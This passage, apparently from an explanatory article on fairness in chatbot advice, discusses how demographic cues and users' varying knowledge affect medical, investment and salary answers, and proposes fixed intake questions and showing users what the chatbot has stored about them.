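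The facts also have to be relevant. In the medical exam questions that Xiao and colleagues wrote, misleading background details made the models' answers less equal. A user who tells a chatbot her life story may therefore add more demographic cues than useful information.

Telling users to write better prompts works best for people who already know which details matter. An experienced investor will mention debts, emergency savings and the date when the money is needed. Someone who has never invested may ask only where to put $5,000, so the model's answer rests on assumptions about everything else. In the lifetime simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, poor financial knowledge made as much difference as gender. Prompting advice could therefore narrow the gender gap among experienced investors while leaving beginners further behind.

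A chatbot could reduce this problem by asking everyone for the same few facts before it gives advice. For salary questions, these might be the job title, location, years of experience and any competing offers. Fixed questions also prevent the chatbot from questioning some groups more than others.

It would also help to show users what the chatbot has stored about them, as *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends. A woman who sees that the chatbot has her name but not her experience would know to add it. She could also ask the question several times with and without her name to see whether the figure changes.
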